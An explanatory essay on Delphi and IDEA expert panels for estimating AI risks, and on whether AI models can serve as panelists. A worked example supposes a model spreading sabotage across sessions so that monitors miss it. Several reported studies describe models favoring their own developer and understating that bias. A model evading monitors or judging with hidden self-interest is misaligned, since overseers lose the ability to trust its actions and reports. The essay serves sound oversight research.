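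The chat groups were also more likely to improve when their most talkative member's first estimate was on the right side. But talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, so their accuracy didn't justify their extra influence. Becker and colleagues recommend equal participation. A Delphi facilitator can arrange this by collecting one written explanation from each panelist and giving each explanation similar space. An IDEA facilitator has to do it live, for example by letting every overseer speak once before anyone speaks twice.

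The timing and layout of feedback may also matter. Fish and colleagues (2020) studied Delphi surveys on which outcomes medical trials should measure. They recommend that researchers report how they presented results to panelists and how much time passed between rounds.

### What private revision adds

A private second estimate lets panelists keep an unpopular view without defending it to the group, or drop a view they just defended without embarrassment. But they still remember the numbers they have just seen, so keeping the estimate private reduces the pressure to agree in public more than it reduces anchoring.

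Panelists can also anchor on their own first estimates. Barrios and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Jurian Meijering and Hilde Tobi in which panelists who were reminded of their earlier ratings changed them less. A reminder may help a well-informed dissenter resist the majority, but it may also keep a mistaken panelist from learning. Asking everyone to explain their second estimate, whether or not they changed it, is probably more useful than hiding the first, since panelists usually remember roughly what they said.

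Panelists using the IDEA protocol seem most likely to lose their independence during discussion. Anca Hanea's team measured this loss among the geopolitical forecasters in the IARPA tournament (*Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, 2016). They judged it relatively modest and found that improvements in the groups' accuracy made up for it. They measured dependence as the average correlation between members of the same group, after allowing for how the events turned out, and found it was effectively the same before and after discussion.

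This result is encouraging but may not carry over to AI overseers. The forecasters probably followed the same news, so they may have had little independence to lose through discussion. Overseers who have examined different parts of a system have more independence to lose, though they also have more information to share. An average over many questions can also hide a few on which one persuasive person misled the whole group. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come just from thinking again, as in the other tests of IDEA.

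The forecasters' ranges narrowed after discussion, much as the Zurich students became more confident. But those who were more active in the discussion did not give noticeably narrower ranges than the rest. Hanea and colleagues therefore suspect that people narrowed their ranges because they had seen everyone else's, not because of what they learned in the discussion. If so, a facilitator could share reasons and best estimates between rounds but withhold the ranges, though nobody seems to have tested this.

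### Agreement on a wrong answer

Suppose five overseers estimate how many of 100 sabotage attempts a company's monitors would flag. The true number is 55. Overseer A has seen transcripts in which the model spread its sabotage over several sessions and the monitors missed it. The facilitator sends back only the estimates, and A assumes the others know about some additional safeguard.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
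|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 50 | 70 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 75 | 45 |
| Final estimate | 74 | 75 | 76 | 79 | 81 | 77 | 7 |

The panel now looks far more certain, but its average has moved away from the truth. The true number fell within the range of the first estimates, 50 to 95, but is outside the range of the final ones, 74 to 81. A company's board that saw only the final estimates would probably conclude that the monitors flag about three-quarters of attempts, give or take a few.

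The members' average squared error still fell, from 630 to 491. As with Brier scores, it equals the squared error of the panel's average estimate, which rose from 400 to 484, plus the variance of the estimates, which fell from 230 to about 7. Only D and E, who had been furthest off, ended closer to the truth, while A, B and C ended further away. A report that gave only the members' average score would show an improvement, even though the joint estimate got worse.

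*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) reanalyzed 2,236 trials from six experiments and found that estimates moved closer together in 90% of them. People who revised their estimates after an open discussion, or after exchanging numbers on equal terms, were more likely to become more accurate than less accurate, even when their group's average became less accurate. Because estimates nearly always converge, convergence is very weak evidence that a panel has found the right answer. Two panels can also converge on different answers, as two panels on AI-assisted cyberattacks did.

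Estimates can converge completely without anyone making a mistake. Pilgrim and Becker give a formula for how much weight a person should put on their own estimate when it is independent of the group's: the variance of the group's error divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the person's own error. If four equally good, independent overseers each have errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of the other three has an error variance of 100/3, or about 33, so each overseer should give their own estimate a weight of 33/(100 + 33), or one quarter. All four then arrive at the plain average of the first estimates. The spread falls to zero, but the average and its standard error of 5 points are unchanged.

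An analyst measuring the panel's uncertainty should therefore start from the first estimates. Their spread doesn't reflect errors that all the panelists share, but it isn't affected by the feedback. The final estimates may still be the better guide to the answer, particularly if panelists changed them because of new evidence. A joint verdict should give both sets, along with each panelist's reasons for any large change. In the example, a board would see that A had moved by 24 and could ask why, which would reveal the transcripts that the other four overseers had never seen.

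However, publishing the first estimates could make them less honest. In Zurich, the students' first answers seemed to vary more when nobody else would see them. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people who expect others to see their estimates may avoid extreme ones. The facilitator could reduce this effect by publishing the first estimates under codenames and only after the verdict, though codenames do little to hide identities on a panel of four.

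## What happened when expert panels estimated AI risks this way?

Researchers have used IDEA or Delphi to estimate AI risks in at least three studies since the start of 2025. The panelists' written reasons showed quite clearly what they disagreed about. But their estimates varied a lot, and there is still very little real-world data to check them against.

### Two groups with the same files

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop that SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, ran using the IDEA protocol. In the scenario, a criminal group has already used a targeted phishing email to get into a large company's systems. The panelists estimated the chance that the group would then succeed in creating and installing malware with an AI model's help. They were told that professional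 forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%.

Each question described one of five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises for testing AI models, and asked panelists to assume it was the hardest task the model could solve. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest of these tasks and five and a half hours for the hardest.

SaferAI invited twenty experts, nine of whom attended, and put people from the same organization in different groups. Both groups received the same files and had 15 minutes per task: seven and a half to read and make a first estimate, five to see each other's estimates and discuss them, and two and a half to estimate again. Seven experts completed all five tasks, but SaferAI later excluded two who misread the question. That left three complete sets of estimates in group A and two in group B. One more expert in each group answered only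 the first two tasks.

These are the groups' average estimates, calculated from the individual answers in the paper's appendix.

| Fastest human time on the task | Group A, first and second estimates | Group B, first and second estimates | Gap before and after discussion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.0%, 28.3% | 41.8%, 27.0% | 11.8, 1.3 |
| 42 minutes | 43.0%, 41.5% | 27.4%, 27.7% | 15.6, 13.8 |
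| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40.0%, 39.0% | 30.0%, 30.0% | 10.0, 9.0 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 51.7%, 58.3% | 33.5%, 33.0% | 18.2, 25.3 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70.0%, 71.7% | 37.5%, 38.0% | 32.5, 33.7 |

On the fourth task, discussion moved the groups further apart but brought the estimates within each group closer together, so someone watching only one group would have seen a panel reaching agreement. Group A's average rose from about 52% to 58%, while group B's stayed near 33%. Group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after it, and both members of group B ended at 33%.

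One panelist caused most of this widening by raising their estimate from 40% to 55%. Without that change, the gap would have grown only to about 20 points. The gap narrowed on the first three tasks and hardly changed on the fifth. The workshop is therefore weak evidence that separate discussions generally move groups' estimates further apart, but it does show that two panels can each agree internally on very different answers.

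Discussion also seems to have corrected a mistake. Group B's first average on the easiest task was high because one expert estimated 75%, then lowered it to 30% after five minutes of discussion. The other six first estimates on that task were between 25% and 35%.

The groups differed before discussion could have had much effect. On the second task, every first estimate in group A was higher than every first estimate in group B. With so few people, this could easily be luck. A random split of five people with fixed opinions into groups of three and two will put all of one group's estimates above all of the other's one time in five.

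The later first estimates were also not really independent, because by the fifth task the panelists had already discussed four similar ones. One member of group B explained a first estimate on the fifth task by citing a suggestion from earlier discussion to pay more attention to whether an exercise resembled a real network and less to how hard it was. The 32.5-point gap on that task existed before anyone discussed the task, but earlier discussions may have helped create it. A facilitator with several related questions should collect first estimates on all of them before the panel discusses any.

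### What the two groups disagreed about

Group A thought that a model that could solve hard exercises would help many criminal groups a great deal, because their technical skills are limited. Group B thought that the exercises were isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use an AI model well. Both arguments are reasonable. A study that gave people of limited skill a realistic hacking job, with and without the model, might resolve the disagreement, but more exercises of the same kind would not.

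The disagreement was large enough to affect a decision. On the hardest task, group A's final average implied that AI would nearly triple the attackers' chance of success, from 25% to 72%, while group B's implied an increase by about half, to 38%. The average of the five final estimates was 58%, 12 points away from the nearest panelist's estimate. That average also depended on the sizes of the groups, and would have been about 51% with two people in group A and three in group B.

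A government that received only the 58% would not know that the panelists had split over what the evidence meant. The two groups were accidentally a version of the two-panel check that Khodyakov and colleagues recommend. The obvious next step was to give each group the other's written reasons and ask for a third estimate. SaferAI did not do this, so it is unclear how much of the gap would have remained.

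Some of the remaining differences may have come from the wording. Panelists asked whether "can solve" meant once or reliably, how well the company was defended, and how long the attackers had, and Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were answering with slightly different assumptions. A few panelists also said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had pushed their estimates upward. The 25% starting figure probably influenced the estimates too, since several answers in group B were within one percentage point of it.

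### Fifty estimates from each expert

SaferAI's larger follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used a human panel for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert considered ten factors at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates. The factors included the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks per group per year, the chance of getting through each stage and the damage per attack. Because IDEA's four-step question requires four numbers per estimate, a full round meant 200 numbers from each expert, plus reasons.

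Murray, Barrett and colleagues report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that one such scenario takes experts up to a month of part-time work. The project used human experts for one of its nine scenarios and AI-simulated experts for the other eight. The time required of experts seriously limits the use of detailed models. Experts who understand both AI and the relevant danger are also scarce, and most of those SaferAI approached did not join.

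The follow-up fixed several problems from the earlier workshop. It defined "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten. The experts received some training in forecasting and made their first estimates on their own before an online workshop. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, led the discussion and questioned the experts' reasoning.

The experts still disagreed widely, especially about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Their probability estimates varied much less, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attacks has no such limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the experts considered more capable models.

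Disagreements about individual quantities matter because the model multiplies the quantities together. Suppose two experts agree on an attack's chance of success, but one gives figures three times as high as the other's for the number of groups, the attacks per group and the damage per attack. Their estimates of total damage then differ by a factor of 27, even though no single disagreement looks extreme.

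The researchers combined the answers using a form of linear pooling, drawing possible outcomes from one expert at a time. This at least kept the experts' disagreement visible. The resulting distribution of total damage was so lopsided that its average was higher than at least three-quarters of the outcomes. A company's board should therefore see the whole distribution, or at least the median and a high percentile alongside the average.

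The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as one might expect from people who have the same information and know that others disagree. The correlation between width and distance, calculated separately for each expert, varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts took account of the disagreement, and others seemed to ignore it. This does not test calibration, since the whole group could be wrong. It would also be a poor test for overseers with unequal access to information, because one who has seen decisive evidence should be both far from the rest and confident.

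A few answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate was only a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value. Another gave the same estimate for one factor at all five capability levels. This expert may have concluded that the tasks were irrelevant, or may have been tired after dozens of similar questions. An online form could immediately flag such answers for the expert to confirm.

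The choice of test may also have influenced the estimates. The researchers described AI capability with Cybench for some factors and with BountyBench for others. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Estimates rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task with BountyBench. The experts may have found BountyBench more relevant, or the five tasks chosen from it may have covered a wider range of difficulty.

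The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish them so that other experts can say which ones are wrong, which seems sensible. Another reason for caution is that the method captures experts' uncertainty about the average attack better than it captures rare, very large losses. The methodology paper warns that this probably leads to underestimates where a few attacks cause most of the damage, and recommends modeling extreme cases separately.

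### A reviewer faces three false estimates

SaferAI also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice false probabilities. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe sending one cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities for an attack without AI. They had changed three of the probabilities and rewritten the reasons given for them to match. They told the expert that the scenario might contain false values, but not how many or where.

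| Stage of the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Would not expect this to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three altered estimates, each time arguing for a value closer to the original. This is encouraging because the false reasons were plausible. But one reviewer is a very small sample, and people warned about false values read more carefully than usual. The published log also leaves out the nine genuine estimates. If the reviewer criticized most of those too, the result would be less impressive.

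The objections were also mild. SaferAI considered the 85% estimate 35 points too high, but the reviewer called it "a little high" and suggested 60%, which is still 10 points above the original. The reviewer may have believed 60% was right, or the 85% may have anchored their judgment.

The test concerned ordinary attacks, which the industry has some data on and long experience with. It doesn't show that experts would spot a false estimate of how much AI helps attackers, let alone one of whether a model might sabotage its developer. Overseers could run a similar check on their own panel by telling everyone that a practice file contains a few planted errors, then counting how many each panelist finds. The real evidence should contain no planted errors.

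### 272 experts and 24 risks

The largest study covers many more risks in much less detail. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination and fraud to cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue their own goals. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the participants included safety experts from the British and Korean government institutes. So staff of some likely overseers have already taken part in a structured elicitation, though as individuals.

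Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. If nothing changed, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

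Between rounds, the researchers sent panelists histograms of the ratings and a summary of the panelists' anonymous comments, with the original comments underneath. In the published example, which concerns AI systems with goals of their own, an AI model wrote the summary. It covers 12 comments, although 125 panelists had claimed expertise in that risk, so a panelist who read only the summary would have learned the views of just the few who had commented.

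In later rounds, the questionnaire already contained each panelist's previous answers. This saves a lot of time with 24 risks but also makes it easy to leave an answer unchanged without reconsidering it. As mentioned earlier, panelists who are reminded of their earlier ratings change them less.

Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but not how much they changed from round to round, so their results can't show whether the feedback brought the experts together, or in which direction. Other researchers could work this out from the public data. It would be especially useful to check whether experts who had given a high chance of catastrophe moved down toward the majority, since a few high estimates can have a large effect on the averages.

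Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, which is good retention for a Delphi study of this length. It would still help to know whether the 58 who left were more or less worried than those who stayed.

### How much weight the 272-expert averages can bear

The paper gives a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the average estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The interval describes how much that average might have changed if the researchers had recruited different experts of the same kind. It does not cover errors that the whole field shares, so the true chance may well lie outside it.

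The interval also indicates how much the experts disagreed. With 120 people rating this risk, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of roughly 26 points, which is more than the average itself. Since no answer can be below zero, many must have been well under 21.5% and a few far above it. For example, if four in five experts had said 10% and the rest 70%, the average would be 22% and the standard deviation 24 points, but the median would be only 10%. The finding that 18 risks reach 10% might look quite different if it were based on medians.

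Saeri and colleagues write that the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is. The experts agreed much more on who would be harmed and who should act. For instance, they generally held that ordinary users are highly vulnerable and that the developers of general-purpose AI bear much of the responsibility. The researchers add that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so better evidence won't resolve it.

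The order of the risks is also less certain than it looks in a ranked list. The top five had average severity ratings between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they were practically tied. The order changed when the researchers asked everyone to name the three risks that concerned them most. Unsafe use of AI and excessive reliance on it came eighth on that list but twentieth by severity. Only 27% of experts put the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, in their top three.

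Several definitions were open to different interpretations, although the researchers had tested the survey on six people beforehand. They deliberately kept the description of practical precautions short, so one expert might have imagined a few company policies and another a strict licensing law. The harm scale had a gap between "severe", which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which began at $100 billion. Panelists also struggled to rate harm to AI systems, because the scale covered only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment. The researchers left that risk out of their main charts. An IDEA discussion might have cleared up some of these points, but such a discussion is hard to arrange for 272 people.

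The risks also shouldn't be added together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the risks can overlap. For example, a single AI-assisted biological attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If all the risks were different descriptions of the same few disasters, the combined chance could be as low as the highest single figure, 21.5%. The experts weren't asked for a combined estimate, so a government that wanted one would have to ask them directly.

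### Much lower figures from forecasting tournaments

The forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite produced far lower estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, ranging from 0.01% to 0.35%. The highest is about one-sixtieth of the Delphi panel's 21.5%.

Much of the difference could come from the definition. One of the tournaments counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people, 800 times as many as the Delphi study required. The Delphi study also counted disasters that caused $100 billion in financial losses. That threshold is far easier to meet than a million deaths, since estimates of the yearly damage from cybercrime already reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The 21.5% and 0.35% estimates would be consistent if one in 60 catastrophes by the Delphi definition grew into a disaster on the tournament's scale.

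The participants were different too. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because few general forecasters know enough to compare 24 technical risks. They acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. But specialists may know about dangers that general forecasters miss, so the lower figures aren't obviously better.

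The researchers describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That threshold is a thousand times lower than theirs for deaths and twice as high for money, so agreement between the forecasts is weak support. A tenfold difference can also change a decision that has a fixed limit. For example, a regulator that tolerated a 5% risk would allow a system at 2% and forbid it at 20%.

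The exact number may matter less for setting priorities. A 1% chance of a million deaths means 10,000 expected deaths, which would justify a large prevention effort even if the Delphi panel's estimates were 20 times too high. A government making a release decision would need to know how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from who gave the estimates. Researchers could find out by asking both specialists and superforecasters about both thresholds, a million deaths and 800 million, over the same period.

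## Can AI models serve as members of a panel?

AI models can produce quick, cheap and often reasonable estimates, but a panel of them provides far fewer independent judgments than it has members. Speed and scale are still good reasons for overseers to consider using them. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study with human experts typically takes three to four months, and a developer can release a new model in that time. SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios required thousands of estimates, far more than its nine human experts could supply. When Lorenz and Fritz put SaferAI's ransomware questions to a panel of simulated experts, the exercise took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with one model and $76 with another.

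### How Scalable Delphi works

Scalable Delphi uses language models as both the panelists and the facilitator.

1. An analyst writes the question and assembles the evidence.
2. Five copies of one model receive both, each with a different persona, which is a short description of an expert to imitate. The cybersecurity personas are a defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
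3. Each copy gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons without seeing the others' answers.
4. An AI mediator writes an anonymous summary of the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of disagreement. It doesn't recommend a number.
5. Each copy reads the summary and confirms or revises its estimate.
6. The analyst takes the mean or median of the final estimates.

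The analyst has a record of every prompt and answer, and can change the evidence or the wording and run the whole panel again.

### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz couldn't check estimates of ransomware risk against reality, so they had panels predict published scores on three hacking benchmarks: Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, which asks AI agents to write attacks that exploit known software flaws. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other rates with short descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing rate.

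The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two frontier models in the study, correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the visible rates. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench scores without showing any other scores, the errors were roughly three to four times as large, so the models were not simply remembering the scores.

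Some of these correlations are less impressive than they sound. On BountyBench, agents repair many flaws but detect very few, so a panel that knew only the average score for each kind of task would reach a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the panels' correlation was at best about 0.71. Guessing a score that lies between known ones is also easier than judging a model that outperforms all its predecessors. On CyberGym, the panels were furthest off when the hidden agent had done better than every agent they could see.

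These tests also left out most of the Delphi method, because each panel answered once, with no mediator and no revision. The results show how well the average answer of five simulated experts performs, but not whether exchanging views would improve it.

The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals, and an overseer who treated the upper bound as a worst case would too often find the true rate above it.

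### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also reran SaferAI's malware workshop, in which the two human groups ended up 16.6 points apart on average. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5.0 points of the group with the higher estimates. The Opus 4.1 panel was 12.8 points from that group and generally above it. Because the human groups disagreed with each other, a model's agreement with one of them doesn't show that the model was right.

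On SaferAI's ransomware scenario, both AI panels came close to the human experts on probabilities but did not agree on quantities. The comparison uses the median final estimates for the most capable AI model in the scenario.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
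| Total attacks per year (the two multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

An overseer using Opus 4.1 would expect about 19 times as many attacks as one using GPT-5.1. Both models' written reasons included the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so the reasons don't explain the gap.

SaferAI simulated its own experts for the same scenario, using five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%. Opus 4.1 had estimated far more attackers than the same human experts, so a government couldn't correct AI panelists' estimates by scaling them all up or all down. The human estimates may be wrong too, but at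 least one of the two models must be badly off.

The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. SaferAI tried a second round, found that it made little difference to the quality of the estimates, and used only one round. The simulated experts were sometimes inconsistent, estimating less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, even though the prompt explained that a model able to solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones.

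A human expert checked SaferAI's simulated estimates for implausible values, but current AI still appeared to make attacks less harmful in two of the eight scenarios without a human panel. SaferAI partly attributes this to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the ranges for attacks without AI. A range that leaves out rare, very damaging attacks lowers the estimated average damage even if the best estimate stays the same.

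### Why five personas are not five judges

Lorenz and Fritz measured how far apart the ransomware estimates were, in percentage points, when they changed either the persona or the underlying model.

| Comparison | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas on the same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| The same persona on different models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Changing the model made twice as much difference as changing the persona, even before the panelists saw each other's answers. Personas give the five copies of a model different points of view, but all five copies learned from the same training data. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialist personas in the malware study with five identical superforecasters, the panel's estimates moved by only 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points with Opus 4.1.

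A rough calculation suggests that extra personas add little. By the earlier formula for the variance of an average, *n* panelists whose errors have correlation *r* are equivalent to *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent ones. Suppose each estimate is the sum of a tendency of the model and a smaller slant from the persona. Since 4.8 is twice 2.4, the model's tendency contributes about four times as much variance as the persona's slant, which makes *r* about 0.8. Five personas are then equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent judges. This is an overestimate, because it ignores any mistakes that the two models share.

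After mediation, the personas' estimates were only half a point apart, which a board could mistake for certainty. The gap between the models hardly changed, but each panel ran on a single model and never saw the other panel's estimates, so the procedure did nothing to bring the two together. A panel that mixed models might have converged too. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and the disagreement between models.

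One question in the ransomware study shows how a member of a simulated panel can give up a correct answer because the others disagree. The question was about the average ransom. According to the briefing sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The human experts took the question to be about victims who pay. In each AI panel, four of the five personas started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000. The fifth persona in the Opus 4.1 panel read the question correctly and first estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported that one expert was notably higher than the rest, this persona cut its estimate to $275,000 and explained, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward."

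The matching GPT-5.1 persona kept its estimate and pointed out that the others might be answering a different question. The Opus 4.1 personas had not mentioned in their written reasons that they read the question differently, so the mediator could not pass this on. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' longer reasoning records, so a facilitator should keep those records. After the researchers reworded the question, every persona's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

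### Different models make similar mistakes

Using models from several companies helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

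When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single model did as well as the whole panel, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many of those sentences. But Kohli got a similar result when the models had to pick the better of two answers: the panel was worth about two independent judges.

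Results on legal questions are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

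*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates how dependent the models are, because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. Two forecasters who say about 50% to everything will both be about 50 points too low whenever an event happens and 50 points too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors will correlate almost perfectly even if neither has influenced the other. Hanea's team allowed for outcomes when it measured dependence among human forecasters, and a fair comparison would do the same. Still, all three models overestimated how often events would happen, so they do share a bias.

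Many of these models are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time in one large collection of test results and 60% of the time in another. It also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

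Mixing models seems to make discussion more useful. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 events, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. When three different models were given the same background information, a standard measure of error fell by about 4%. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. The evidence is fairly weak, because the 4% gain would narrowly miss statistical significance after a standard correction for the study's four comparisons.

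### Following the group

AI agents can follow a majority even though they have no careers to protect. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) describes agents that abandon correct judgments to do so. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models by showing each one seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 13.3% of trials, compared with about 32% for people in Asch's experiment.

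Conformity depended on how the peers were labeled. It rose to 16.7% when they were labeled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were labeled as members of another, even though some of the groups were just "blue" and "green". It rose to 19.6% when they were labeled as safety-aligned. A mediator should therefore remove model names and credentials from the summary, as Delphi already does with the names of human panelists.

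In Asch's experiment, one person who gave the right answer was enough to stop most participants from conforming to the majority. For the models, a correct peer from the majority's group made no difference, and when the majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct peer from the other group raised conformity to 21.4%. A lone AI dissenter may therefore do little to protect a mixed panel from conformity.

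Asking the models to reason before answering cut conformity without labels from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of labels. But Soffer and colleagues cite other research which found that reasoning also makes models less willing to accept a correct majority. They recommend collecting independent judgments before agents see each other's answers. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), giving each agent different evidence also helps avoid herding.

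### When a model judges its own developer

A model on a safety panel may have to judge the company that made it or a closely related system. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own maker's controversies more favorably than other companies'. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

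The bias also affects probability estimates. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities to users considering an investment in Anthropic than to users considering one in OpenAI, and they rarely admitted the bias. GPT models showed no such bias on this question, although OpenAI's models had favored their maker in Finke and Casper's study. An overseer therefore can't clear a model for the panel based on one test.

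Betley and colleagues also had coding agents grade answers that all came from the same model but were labeled with different models' names. Anthropic's agent gave higher scores to answers labeled as Claude's than to those labeled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's. The effects in the study were often small, but Betley and colleagues warn that a bias toward systems from the same company would undermine the use of models in safety evaluations.

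Models can favor their own answers even when the names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions without knowing who had written them, and each ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models in their own family, after allowing for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Overseers should therefore exclude every model made by the developer under review. A competitor's model may also be biased, so overseers should report each model's estimate separately.

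### Uses that don't require independence

AI models are most useful to a panel in jobs where people can check the result, and the best of these is probably testing the wording of questions. A facilitator could put each draft question to several models and see whether their answers fall into separate clusters, as the ransom estimates did. This would produce some false alarms, since the human experts understood the ransom question, but rewording a clear question takes little effort.

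Models could also draft counterarguments. If every overseer says a monitor would catch most sabotage, a facilitator could ask a model for the strongest argument that it wouldn't, and the overseers could check that argument against their own evidence. None of these studies tested whether this improves a human panel's estimates. The facilitator should wait until the overseers have submitted their first private estimates, to avoid anchoring them. The facilitator should also ask for arguments in both directions, because models can be more persuasive than people.

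Overseers could rerun an old expert panel with AI models to help decide when to reconvene the human experts. Lorenz and Fritz used a GPT-5.1 panel to repeat a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, then added observations made after 2018. The panel's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. This drop is surprisingly large, given that the new data covered only a few years and were close to the earlier trend. Some of it may be chance variation between runs. An overseer could run the panel several times with and without the new data, and reconvene the experts if the difference persists.

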